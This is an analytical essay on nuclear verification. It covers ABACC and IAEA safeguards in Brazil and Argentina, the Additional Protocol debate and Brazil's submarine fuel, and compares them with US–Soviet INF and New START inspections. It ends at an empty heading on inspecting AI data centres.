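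ABACC and the IAEA also share equipment. They have agreed on about forty sets of procedures for using instruments jointly, and they plan purchases together. In 2024, ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in Argentina and Brazil. ABACC also developed software for auditing plant records, which the IAEA adopted for joint audits in 2004. At three Argentine power plants and one in Brazil, monitoring equipment automatically sends ABACC data on its own condition, so technicians can repair a fault before it leaves a long gap in the record.

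ABACC and the IAEA save money by sharing a camera only if each trusts the pictures no matter which of them installed it. The agencies therefore agree in advance on how to install, check and service the equipment. They also jointly certify that a camera works as intended, and have done so remotely. If an operator found a way to defeat a shared camera, though, neither agency would have footage from a separate one to reveal the deception, and inspectors would have to rely on seals and on measuring the material again.

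### The covered centrifuges at Resende

The arrangement's hardest test was at Resende, about 160 kilometres north-west of Rio de Janeiro, where the state company Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB) was preparing to open an enrichment plant. The plant would make fuel for Brazil's power reactors, using centrifuges that the country's navy had developed.

Uranium arrives at such a plant in steel cylinders as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas when warmed. The centrifuges spin the gas and separate it into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream, called tails, with less. Inspectors weigh the cylinders, measure the enrichment with radiation detectors and take samples for laboratory analysis. In 2024, ABACC's inspectors first used a sampling method that ABACC had developed, at an enrichment plant under the Common System. The method traps the uranium in alumina pellets,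 so nobody has to ship a container of the gas.

The inspectors then check two balances:

uranium in feed = uranium in product + uranium in tails

uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in tails

Suppose a plant takes in 10,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which contains 71.1 kilograms of uranium-235. If the product is 4 percent uranium-235 and the tails are 0.3 percent, there should be 1,111 kilograms of product and 8,889 kilograms of tails. The product should contain 44.4 kilograms of uranium-235 and the tails 26.7, for a total of 71.1. If the operator hides 100 kilograms of product, neither the total uranium nor the uranium-235 will balance, and the operator will have to falsify the other cylinders as well.

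Inspectors cannot tell from these balances whether the operator has also enriched undeclared uranium. He might bring in a secret cylinder, run it through the centrifuges at night and remove the product and tails before the next visit, and all the declared material would still balance. To catch him, inspectors can arrive unannounced and swab surfaces for traces of uranium. Swabs work well if he has made highly enriched uranium, but they reveal much less if the secret product has the same enrichment as the declared one.

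Inspectors therefore benefit from knowing how much the plant could enrich if it ran all year. If its centrifuges could process 15,000 kilograms of feed and the operator declares 10,000, inspectors will want to know why the rest of the capacity stood idle. They can estimate capacity from the number and size of the centrifuges, and look for extra pipes through which someone could feed or remove gas. They need to see the centrifuge hall to do both.

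In April 2004, American newspapers reported that Brazil had refused to let IAEA inspectors see behind the panels it had put around its centrifuges at Resende. The government argued that the centrifuges were an original Brazilian design and that inspectors could pass its secrets to competitors. Some outside analysts suspected that Brazil was instead hiding foreign designs or parts. It is hard to tell from outside which explanation is right, because the panels would look the same either way.

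The IAEA had another reason to object, which was that it did not want to give other countries an excuse to cover their centrifuges less than two years after Iran's secret enrichment work had come to light. Brazil could answer that the Quadripartite Agreement requires the IAEA to take account of the need to protect technological secrets and limits routine inspections to agreed points. The plant had not yet opened, so the parties still had to negotiate those points.

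They reached an agreement in late 2004, and the plant formally opened in 2006. Brazil kept the centrifuges covered but gave inspectors a better view of the pipes and valves around them. This was a reasonable compromise, because an operator enriching undeclared uranium would need somewhere to connect a cylinder, and inspectors who could follow the pipes had a good chance of noticing it. But inspectors still could not determine the plant's capacity by examining the machines, so they had to estimate it from what the plant consumed and produced, which is less reliable if the operator controls when it runs at full power.

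ABACC took part because the rules for inspecting the plant needed its agreement as well as Brazil's and the IAEA's. Its inspectors also worked around covered centrifuges. Brazil already used similar covers at the navy's enrichment site at Iperó, where ABACC and the IAEA had found a way to inspect. Marzo and colleagues report that the two agencies use unannounced inspections and swabs, among other methods, at enrichment plants, which partly makes up for what inspectors cannot see.

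ABACC did not publicly press Brazil to remove the panels hiding its centrifuges at Resende, and Argentina had little reason to want it to. Argentina had secrets to protect at its own enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, where any right ABACC won at Resende would also have applied. Reciprocity makes inspection acceptable to both partners, but it also gives them a common interest in limiting it. The IAEA had no centrifuges of its own to protect, and it asked for more access. ABACC was satisfied before the IAEA was, and the IAEA obtained better access for both agencies.

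Relations at the plant have since become routine. In December 2025, according to ABACC (2025), six of its inspectors and six from the IAEA took a course on inspecting Brazil's enrichment plants. Part of the course took place at Resende, and INB and the navy's technology centre helped run it.

### Three decades without a public accusation

ABACC has never publicly accused Argentina or Brazil of diverting material. For 2024, its secretariat found "no evidence of non-compliance" with the treaty. ABACC carried out more than 3,200 inspections in its first thirty years and must have found many discrepancies, since every large plant has some. It presumably resolved them with the operators or, failing that, through its commission, and no government other than Argentina's and Brazil's can know how serious they were.

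How reassuring this silence is depends on how likely ABACC would be to find a diversion and disclose it. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 5 percent chance that one of the two countries is diverting material, and an 80 percent chance that ABACC would find and disclose any diversion. After a year with no report, the outsider should lower the first estimate to about 1 percent. If the outsider thinks the two governments would keep half of ABACC's discoveries secret, that estimate should fall only to about 3 percent.

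If ABACC reports no anomaly in Brazil, an Argentine commissioner only has to ask whether its inspectors would have found a diversion, because the secretariat would have told him of any anomaly. Countries such as Chile or the United States must also ask whether ABACC found an anomaly and did not disclose it, so the lack of a report should reassure them less than it reassures Argentina. The IAEA's separate measurements help to close that gap, since Brazil and Argentina have no authority over what the IAEA concludes.

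The IAEA's conclusions are not fully independent of ABACC's, however, because the two agencies share some cameras and sample the same items. Both also build their inspections around what Brazil and Argentina declare, so the fact that neither has reported undeclared plants like those Iraq hid is only weak evidence that none exist.

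## Whether ABACC can stand in for the Additional Protocol

The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA information and access to look for undeclared activities, the weakest part of inspection in Brazil and Argentina. Neither country has signed it, and both governments argue that ABACC already gives other countries enough assurance. In 2011 the main nuclear exporters partly accepted this argument in a rule on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

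### The exporters' compromise

Enrichment and reprocessing plants can make weapon material directly, but for decades the Nuclear Suppliers Group only told its members to show restraint in selling them. In February 2004, after investigators exposed a smuggling network that sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, President George W. Bush proposed a ban on sales to any country that did not already have a full-scale plant. Several members disliked another permanent division between countries, like the one in the NPT. The group began to draft a list of conditions that any buyer could in theory meet.

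Brazil and Argentina objected to one of these conditions, that the buyer must have an Additional Protocol. Both belong to the group, which decides by consensus, so either could block the text. Under a compromise the members reached in June 2011, suppliers should sell only to a country that has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force or, "pending this", applies safeguards with the IAEA that include "a regional accounting and control arrangement for nuclear materials". The IAEA's Board must have approved the arrangement.

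Brazil and Argentina already qualified for the exception because the Board had approved the Quadripartite Agreement in 1991. Euratom's members without nuclear weapons also have a regional arrangement, but they do not need the exception because the Protocol has been in force for them since 2004. Although the exception is worded generally, in practice it helps only Brazil and Argentina, which pressed for it.

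Brazil and Argentina could present the exception as recognition of ABACC. Carlos Feu Alvim, ABACC's first Brazilian secretary, and Leonam dos Santos Guimarães wrote in Nuclear Engineering International in 2012 that the Nuclear Suppliers Group had recognised mutual inspections as an additional assurance, and that the two countries had no intention of adopting the Protocol. That position fits badly with the exception's words "pending this", which imply that a country using it will eventually adopt the Protocol. But the rule sets no deadline, and fifteen years later both countries still rely on the exception.

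The Nuclear Suppliers Group's acceptance of ABACC has modest commercial value. The group's guidelines are voluntary, and members apply them through their own laws and export licences (Tropepi, 2026, *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*). The guidelines also encourage suppliers to sell enrichment plants in a form that the buyer cannot copy, and Brazil and Argentina already had enrichment technology. Brazil and Argentina mainly gained a precedent, because the exporters whose restrictions had pushed both countries into secret enrichment in the 1970s had accepted a joint inspectorate in place of the Protocol, at least for one kind of decision and for the time being.

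### The case for neighbours

Brazil argues that it has already done everything the NPT legally requires. At the treaty's review conference in May 2026, Brazil (2026) said that comprehensive safeguards agreements are the required standard, and that the Protocol is voluntary and may not be made a condition for using treaty rights. This is legally correct. Argentina told the same conference that ABACC's system is more demanding than the treaty's safeguards article, because both countries admit each other's inspectors as well as the IAEA's.

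The practical argument for ABACC rests on its inspectors' motives and knowledge. Feu Alvim and Guimarães wrote that the inspectors have a "natural motivation" to stop their neighbour from acquiring the bomb, and Brazil described the principle in 2022 as "neighbors watching neighbors". The inspectors also work in the same small industry as the people they inspect. An Argentine engineer who has spent years on joint courses and visits may hear that a team of Brazilian centrifuge specialists has moved to another site, or that a factory has ordered an unusual grade of steel. No treaty requires governments to report this kind of gossip, and the IAEA would have trouble collecting it.

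ABACC's inspections have also continued since 1992 under governments with very different politics, and neither country has stopped them in a quarrel. Iran applied the Protocol voluntarily for some years without ratifying it, and stopped in 2021. La Nación's *Armas nucleares, fuente de tensión geopolítica*, an opinion piece that favours the Protocol, describes how badly this damaged the IAEA's ability to detect secret work there. A state that had ratified the Protocol would find it harder to leave, but could still refuse inspectors in a crisis. Under ABACC, the neighbour could at least retaliate by refusing inspectors too.

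Brazil also considers it unfair to take on new duties while the nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals. Brazil's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015) explains that the country joined the NPT in 1998 partly because international tensions had eased after the Cold War. Its National Defence Strategy of 2008 ruled out additions to the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament. Carnegie Endowment (2016) found that many South American countries cite slow disarmament as a reason to hesitate over new commitments. The United States has an Additional Protocol, but can exclude any activity or location from it on national security grounds.

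Brazil's complaint about disarmament is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that ABACC makes the Protocol unnecessary. Brazil treats the Protocol as a concession it might make in return for progress on disarmament. If ABACC already gave the same assurance, that concession would have little value. The complaint explains why Brazil refuses the Protocol, but it doesn't show that other countries lose nothing from the refusal.

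### What neighbours could miss

*The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers* (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012) describes ABACC's work as "a strict model of safeguards inspections". Critics of the 2011 exception can accept that description, because they object that inspectors who strictly check declared material may still miss undeclared material.

The arithmetic of enrichment shows why this matters. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units, and a modern centrifuge might provide about five a year. A government that wants one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium, about 28 kilograms enriched to 90 percent, could start from declared reactor fuel or undeclared natural uranium. The figures below assume that the waste contains 0.7 percent uranium-235 in the first case and 0.3 percent in the second.

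| Starting material | Uranium needed | Separative work units | Effect on the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared reactor fuel, enriched to 4 percent | about 750 kg | about 1,400 | 750 kg missing from a declared store |
| Undeclared natural uranium | about 6,100 kg | about 5,400 | None |

Starting from natural uranium requires almost four times as much enrichment work, but no declared material goes missing. The government would need to run about 1,100 centrifuges for a year, and the machines would fit in an ordinary industrial building. ABACC and the IAEA could carry out every planned inspection in the country, find that every account balances, and still miss the plant.

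Under the Protocol, the government would also have to hide its uranium mining and centrifuge workshops. Inspectors with a tip could visit the building at short notice, though a determined government might still cheat successfully.

Without the Protocol, the IAEA can still ask for a special inspection, even at an undeclared site. It has hardly ever done so, because the request amounts to an accusation. North Korea refused one in 1993. ABACC's inspectors normally go only to declared facilities, so an Argentine inspector who heard a rumour about an undeclared Brazilian workshop would probably have to take it to his own government.

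The two countries' history also gives limited support to the idea that neighbours would discover undeclared nuclear work even without the Additional Protocol. Regular technical exchanges from 1977 did not reveal Argentina's enrichment plant or the test shafts at Cachimbo. ABACC did not exist then, and its inspectors now know the other country's industry far better than anyone did in 1983, though they know the declared part best.

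It is harder to assess whether Argentina and Brazil are lenient with each other. The dispute over the covered centrifuges at Resende suggested that neither likes to ask for access that it would then have to grant. That does not show that either would overlook a bomb programme in the other, which would be far more dangerous to it than an awkward visit. Their shared interest in privacy more plausibly keeps them from looking into small oddities, and a secret programme would probably look like one at first.

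The Protocol partly addresses Brazil's fear that inspections would expose its industrial secrets. Its "managed access" provisions let a state cover sensitive equipment during a visit as long as inspectors can still answer their question. Germany and the Netherlands host commercial centrifuge plants that also hold valuable secrets, and both accepted the Protocol on top of Euratom's inspections. The European case also counts against the broader argument that ABACC can replace the Protocol. Euratom has permanent inspectors and can punish companies, yet its members did not claim that it made the Protocol unnecessary.

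None of this means that Brazil or Argentina is likely to be hiding something. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor records that Brazil has no stock of separated plutonium and has cleared its highly enriched uranium. Brazil would have to process its declared material further before using it in a bomb, so a secret programme would need somewhere to do that.

### One word in the IAEA's conclusion

Each year, the IAEA concludes that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in the states that have the broader conclusion, but for Brazil and Argentina it concludes this only about declared nuclear material. At the 2026 conference, Brazil cited the IAEA's consistent finding that "no diversion of declared nuclear material has occurred" as a concrete result of its dual system of inspection. That finding is a real result, but it leaves open whether there is undeclared material.

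Egypt, which has no Additional Protocol and no regional inspectorate, receives the same kind of conclusion from the IAEA as Brazil and Argentina. ABACC's inspections may help the IAEA reach its finding with less effort, but they do not let it conclude anything more. Brazil called the arrangement a "double layer of verification" in 2025, but the two layers check roughly the same things.

Signing the Protocol would not change the wording at once. A state with both agreements in force can wait years for the broader conclusion, because the IAEA has to examine its whole nuclear programme and resolve any inconsistencies. Canada waited about five years. Brazil and Argentina would have to give a convincing account of programmes that their armed forces once ran in secret, and some of the people and papers may be gone. ABACC's records, which go back to 1992, would make this easier.

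The weaker wording is not an accusation either. The IAEA also uses satellite images and published information to check countries without the Protocol, and it has not reported any sign of undeclared work in Brazil or Argentina. But if such information raised a question, the IAEA would have less power to send inspectors than it has in countries with the Protocol. An outsider who regards both countries as trustworthy democracies may think that is good enough, but the reassurance then rests largely on the outsider's view of their politics, which could change faster than an inspection system.

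### Argentina waits for Brazil

Argentina has more reason than Brazil to accept the Additional Protocol. A University of Brasília dissertation by Costa on the years from 1995 to 2008 found that both countries rejected the Protocol while their aims diverged. Brazil came to value technological autonomy and international status, while Argentina wanted foreign markets. Argentina sells reactors and nuclear services abroad, so it benefits commercially from a reputation for openness. La Nación reported after the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 that Argentina has signalled that it intends to adopt the Protocol once Brazil is ready.

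President Javier Milei's government has since moved closer to the United States. Infobae's *Argentina y Estados Unidos ratificaron su cooperación bilateral* (2026) describes talks in Washington in late February on small reactors, export controls and the verification of safeguards. The two governments want a new nuclear cooperation agreement to replace the one that expires in 2027. According to Todo Salta's *El Gobierno busca firmar un nuevo acuerdo de cooperación nuclear*, Argentine officials consider the text finished and hope to sign it before the end of 2026. Neither article mentions the Additional Protocol as part of the deal.

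Argentina's formal position did not change either. On 12 May 2026, it asked the NPT review conference to insert the word "voluntary" where the draft declaration discussed the Protocol, and to delete the phrase urging countries to adopt it "as soon as possible" (Argentina, 2026). In the same paragraph, it wanted to replace "assurance" with "confidence", the word used in the 2010 declaration. It also proposed deleting a sentence that, in its view, conflicted with the principle that states are the primary source of safeguards information.

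Argentina's effort to change the draft's wording suggests that it was not preparing to sign the Additional Protocol. Argentina also asked for a paragraph on bilateral and regional inspection, and its foreign minister, in the *Discurso del Sr. Ministro de Relaciones Exteriores, Comercio Internacional y Culto*, recommended ABACC as a model that other regions could copy. ABACC (2025) had hoped that the conference would reaffirm the importance of its system. The conference ended without an agreed declaration, as L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* (2026) reported, so neither the draft wording nor Argentina's changes took effect.

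Argentina could probably negotiate a protocol by itself, although the Quadripartite Agreement that it would supplement has four parties. But Argentina would then have to open its workshops and research plans to the IAEA while Brazil would not, and both countries accepted mutual inspection because their duties were equal. It would also leave Brazil alone in facing pressure to accept a protocol. As long as Argentina stays loyal to Brazil, the more reluctant partner decides how much outsiders may see in both countries.

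### Fuel for a submarine

Brazil's reluctance has much to do with its navy, which has pursued a nuclear-powered submarine since 1979. Admiral Alexandre Rabello de Faria, who runs the navy's nuclear programme, told BBC News Brasil that a nuclear submarine could reach the far end of Brazil's coast in three or four days, while a conventional one would take about fifteen (*Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão*, Correio Braziliense, 2026). The submarine will carry conventional torpedoes. The navy has spent about 40 billion reais since 2008 on this project and four conventional submarines, and expects to launch the nuclear one in 2037, thirteen years later than first planned.

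Submarine fuel is difficult to inspect because it spends months at sea inside a warship, and because its design reveals the reactor's power and how long the vessel can operate before refuelling. The NPT does not forbid naval reactors, and Brazil and Argentina expressly kept the right to build them in the 1991 treaty. Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement requires "special procedures" for nuclear material used to propel any vehicle, including submarines and prototypes. Ordinary safeguards resume when the material is no longer used for propulsion.

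Nobody has yet put such an arrangement into practice. *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017), a legal study from the Federation of American Scientists, lists among the main questions when special procedures begin and what information the state must provide. If they began only when finished fuel entered the reactor, inspectors could measure the uranium through enrichment and fuel fabrication. If they began when the navy received the enriched uranium, inspectors might be unable to monitor a whole fuel factory, including its scrap and processing losses. Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear submarines with American and British help, expects to receive its reactors already fuelled and sealed. The starting point matters much more for Brazil, which makes its own fuel.

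Brazil went too far when it told the 2026 conference that the submarine "does not pose proliferation risk", partly because it will use low-enriched uranium. Nobody can make a practical bomb from low-enriched uranium, but the term covers everything below 20 percent, and uranium near that limit has already had most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. If the navy's fuel were close to 20 percent, about 130 kilograms of it would be enough for one significant quantity. Enriching it further to 90 percent would take about 430 separative work units, a twelfth of the work needed from natural uranium. A secret plant with fewer than a hundred centrifuges could do that in a year, once someone had turned the fuel back into gas.

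The IAEA would therefore worry about whether any naval fuel was missing and whether Brazil had a hidden plant that could use it. Special procedures can address the missing fuel. For example, inspectors might weigh fuel in closed containers before loading, seal the reactor compartment, and check the seals whenever the submarine returned to port. The Additional Protocol is meant for finding hidden plants, and Australia has had one since 1997. Some IAEA officials have suggested that Brazil adopt the Protocol to resolve the difficulty, but Rabello opposes it, arguing that the country cannot accept or negotiate anything that compromises its defence.

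The talks have been slow. The IAEA's *Propulsión nuclear naval* (2024) records that Brazil told the agency in December 2021 that it had decided to begin them. Brazil submitted a first proposal the following May (Brazil 2022). Since then it has consulted the IAEA and ABACC regularly, and senior officials from both have visited the facilities concerned. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, reported to the Board in 2023 and 2024, and Brazil had the reports made public. In March 2026 the talks still had no end date.

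They have less time than the launch date suggests, because Article 13 also applies to prototypes. The navy is assembling a land-based reactor at Iperó, where it also enriches uranium, and Rabello hopes to run it within five years. Brazil would need special procedures before it could treat the prototype's fuel differently from other nuclear material. The first agreement will also set a precedent for countries with worse records, such as Iran, which told the IAEA in 2018 that it might build naval reactors one day.

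ABACC has a role here because it is a party to the Quadripartite Agreement. *Brazilian Nuclear Submarine*, by Duarte, a former head of disarmament affairs at the United Nations, mentions early contacts between Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA before formal consultations began. ABACC already accounts for uranium at the plants that would make the fuel, and its Argentine staff could confirm the quantities that enter and leave the naval programme. This would be useful to Argentina, the neighbour with the most reason to care. But ABACC depends on the Brazilian navy's consent as much as the IAEA does, and a navy that will not show its reactor to IAEA inspectors may be only slightly more willing to show it to Argentine ones.

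### What ABACC replaces

ABACC replaced direct mutual visits and takes some work off the IAEA, but it replaces the Additional Protocol only as a condition of sale under the exporters' rule. The exporters made that decision about two governments they had come to trust, and it does not mean they judged counting declared uranium to be as good as searching for undeclared plants.

Luers's *Nuclear Verification in the South American Cone* reports a proposal for ABACC to also verify that neither country has undeclared material or activities, and to take over responsibilities from the IAEA. A wider mandate would make sense even if the IAEA kept its responsibilities. Brazil and Argentina could agree to declare their workshops, mines and research centres and let ABACC visit them on short notice. This would meet several of Brazil's objections to the Protocol, since both countries would have the same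 duties and no outsider would learn their secrets.

Argentina and Brazil could amend their treaty to give ABACC the powers it would need to do the Additional Protocol's work. Other countries would gain something from this, but less than the two partners, because they would still have to trust ABACC to report what it found. The two governments have not made the change in thirty-five years. They may consider it unnecessary between friends, or each may not want its neighbour to have the extra access either. Whatever the reason, ABACC cannot stand in for the Protocol unless they grant it those powers.

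## American and Soviet inspectors at each other's missile sites

Brazil and Argentina preferred a joint agency to direct mutual inspection because they feared that their governments would quarrel over every anomaly. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) had far more reason to fear each other, yet they inspected each other directly for most of the period from 1988 to 2020, with no joint inspectorate and no outside body checking their work.

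### Counting missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Western European governments had worried most about the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads, and NATO responded by deploying American missiles in Europe from 1983. According to the history in the State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection in principle at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

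Inspectors first checked the numbers the other side had declared, then watched it destroy its missiles and confirmed that it had closed the bases. They could also visit declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year by the end. Over 13 years the United States carried out 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successor states 540, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). Both sides had the same rights, but the Americans had more to inspect because the Soviet Union had declared 133 sites to America's 31 and had more than twice as many missiles to destroy.

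The inspectors worked openly for their own governments. The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, required them to be citizens of the country that sent them. For a short-notice visit, they landed at an agreed airport and only then named the site, and the host had nine hours to get them there. They could enter any building or vehicle on the site that was large enough to hold a banned missile. They could view and measure the missiles only from the outside. If they wanted a photograph, the host took it with the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print.

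Counting missiles is easier than accounting for uranium, some of which can collect in a plant's pipes. Missiles are large, and after 1991 the permitted number was zero, so a single banned missile would have been a violation. But short-notice inspectors went only to sites that the other side had declared at some point. Each government relied on its own satellites and spies to find anything elsewhere, and the treaty forbade either side to interfere with the other's satellites or hide missiles from them.

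### The gate at Votkinsk

The longest inspection took place at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals where the Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20. The plant there still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from an official American history, explains that the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. A banned SS-20 could therefore have left in an SS-25 canister.

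The treaty therefore let the United States station up to 30 inspectors at the plant for 13 years. They could watch the gate day and night and patrol the 4.7-kilometre perimeter, but they could not enter the plant. Soviet staff had to declare any shipment large and heavy enough to be an SS-20 before it reached the gate. The Americans could weigh and measure every vehicle but had to let the smaller and lighter ones go. If Soviet staff said a large vehicle held no missile, they had to show the inspectors that it did not.

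If a railcar held a missile, the Americans could measure its canister and use an X-ray system called CargoScan to measure the stages inside. The second stage of an SS-25 was 3.07 metres long, compared with 2.87 metres for an SS-20, and the SS-25 also had a third stage. Eight times a year, the Americans could ask the Soviets to open a canister and let them look in, but the missile stayed inside.

The Soviet Union could keep its assembly line secret because the American inspectors only had to check whether banned missiles were leaving, and anything that large had to pass through a few exits. Watching the exits would not have worked for the covered centrifuges at Resende, because the uranium for a bomb would fit in a car.

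The Soviet Union had the same right at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until 1987. The United States assembled no missile that resembled a banned one, so the Soviet inspectors had less to find, but the treaty's negotiators still gave them a site for reciprocity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes how the American agency in charge settled many questions, including housing, by asking what the treaty required and how the Soviets were treating Americans at Votkinsk.

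The inspections did not require either side to trust the other. One American inspector at Votkinsk, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, regarded everything as suspect until the Soviets proved otherwise. The Americans lived on a compound of about two and a half acres, had to ask a day ahead to leave it, and always went out with an escort. Former inspectors told the Moscow Times, for *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, that some of them formed lasting friendships with their hosts. Those friendships grew out of the inspection work, whereas Brazilian and Argentine engineers had been on good terms long before they inspected each other.

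### The X-ray dispute

In early 1990, Soviet officials at Votkinsk objected to aspects of CargoScan, including its safety procedures and the storage of its magnetic tapes. On 1 March the Americans asked to scan a railcar with a missile inside, and the Soviets refused because they did not yet accept that the system was ready. Both sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building on the American compound while their governments discussed the problem. On 9 March plant officials announced they were taking the railcar away. The American commander protested and asked them to open the canister, which they did. Two more missiles left that day without a scan.

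Secretary of State James Baker then protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Experts from both governments spent five days at the plant agreeing on changes to the procedures. The Americans were scanning railcars by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

A technical disagreement had reached foreign ministers in less than a month, which is what the founders of ABACC wanted to avoid. The dispute did little harm, partly because inspectors who could not use the X-ray machine could still have a canister opened. The Americans could also have restricted Soviet inspectors' access at Magna in return, and both governments wanted to keep the treaty.

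Less urgent disputes went to the Special Verification Commission, where the two governments met whenever either asked. It held 26 sessions in 13 years, and the governments agreed on 16 amendments to the detailed inspection rules. The commission had no arbitrator, so if the governments could not agree, the aggrieved one could only apply pressure or withdraw from the treaty on six months' notice.

### What other governments learned

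The missiles threatened Europe more than they threatened the United States, but European governments had no inspectors of their own. The study *Implementing the INF-Treaty* points out that only the two superpowers were legally responsible for carrying out the treaty. Countries that hosted their missiles, including Britain, Italy and East Germany, had to consent to inspections on their territory. West Germany promised to destroy its own Pershing IA missiles, but the superpowers' inspectors did not verify that it had done so.

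The protocol also forbade inspectors to disclose what they learned without their own government's permission. Washington could therefore decide what to tell its allies about Votkinsk, and Moscow could decide what to say about Magna. Other governments had to rely on these accounts. They had good reason to believe them while the two sides agreed, because neither had any motive to hide the other's cheating. If one side accused the other of cheating and the accused denied it, other governments would find it much harder to know what to believe.

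### Who inspects under other treaties

Most treaties between two states use the parties' own inspectors, as the INF Treaty did. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose an inspectorate for AI based on their study of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. They worked with a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre during a two-day workshop in April 2026.

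They distinguished three sources of inspectors: the parties themselves, an organisation that the treaty creates, and an existing organisation to which the parties delegate the work. ABACC would be an example of the second and the IAEA's role under the NPT an example of the third. In bilateral treaties, 95 percent of the mechanisms used the parties' own inspectors and 4.9 percent used an institution's. In multilateral treaties, 47.4 percent used an institution's. If each of the 99 mechanisms is either bilateral or multilateral, these percentages fit 58 of 61 bilateral mechanisms using the parties' own inspectors and 18 of 38 multilateral ones using an institution's.

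The paper's explanation is that two states can manage mutual inspection, but hundreds would struggle to coordinate it. It adds that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. Both points are plausible, though institutions supplied the inspectors for less than half of the multilateral mechanisms. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, member states inspect each other's stations.

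The bilateral figure of 95 percent is less impressive than it looks because it counts mechanisms, not treaties. The INF Treaty alone had at least five kinds of inspection, which could count as five mechanisms or as one. The percentages were published without the coding rules, so readers cannot tell how much a few detailed treaties contributed. Washington and Moscow concluded most of the bilateral treaties with elaborate inspections, so the figure may largely reflect the practice of those two rivals.

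The data also do not show whether the inspections worked, how long they lasted, or what other arrangements the parties considered. Brazil and Argentina's choice to rely on an institution's inspectors does look unusual, since very few bilateral mechanisms in the data do so.

### How the inspections ended

INF inspections ended on schedule on 31 May 2001, but the ban on the missiles had no end date. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, which Russia denied. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), American officials said they had given Russia the names of companies that worked on the missile and the coordinates of its tests. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

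Longer inspections might not have prevented this. The Americans at Votkinsk were looking for ballistic missiles, and short-notice inspectors could not go to undeclared sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the verification of the INF Treaty or the two later treaties on long-range weapons, START and New START. He counts satellites and spies as part of the verification system, and his record would not include cheating that went undetected. Detection gave the United States grounds to leave the INF Treaty but did not bring Russia back into compliance. Other governments had no inspectors who could settle the matter.

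New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It replaced the resident inspectors at Votkinsk with a requirement that Russia give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the plant. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, and both used all of them in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. buzb.uz's *New START expires* puts the combined total at more than 300, close to the maximum for the nine years before inspections stopped.

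Up to ten of the yearly inspections were at bases with deployed weapons. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that inspectors could choose one missile, count its warheads and compare the count with the number the host had declared. The host could cover the warheads as long as inspectors could still count them. If one side secretly put an extra warhead on one in ten of its missiles, inspectors who picked ten missiles at random each year would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of the altered missiles in the first year, and a 96 percent chance within three years. The real odds would be somewhat lower, because some inspections were at bomber bases.

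The two governments agreed to pause inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. The United States tried to restart them in 2022, but Russia refused. In February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia also claimed that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States, which American officials denied. The United States then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors.

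Both governments said they were still observing the limits. But NTI's *The End of New START* reports that, for three years running, the State Department could not confirm that Russia was within the warhead limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded it slightly during parts of 2024. Satellite images show how many missile silos there are, but not how many warheads are inside a missile.

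ABACC kept inspecting through the pandemic because that was its secretariat's job and the IAEA was waiting for its reports. The United States and Russia paused their inspections, and either government was free to leave them paused. The war in Ukraine gave Russia a reason to do so. Direct mutual inspection had survived deep hostility in the 1980s because both sides wanted the limits it verified. It stopped when Russia no longer thought those limits were worth admitting American inspectors.

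New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year without verification, but the United States did not formally respond. An American official, Thomas DiNanno, told the Conference on Disarmament that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported. The United States wants China to join the next treaty, and China has refused. In November the American ambassador to NATO said that a treaty among all the nuclear powers was possible, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026).

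## What peer inspectors could check in an AI data centre

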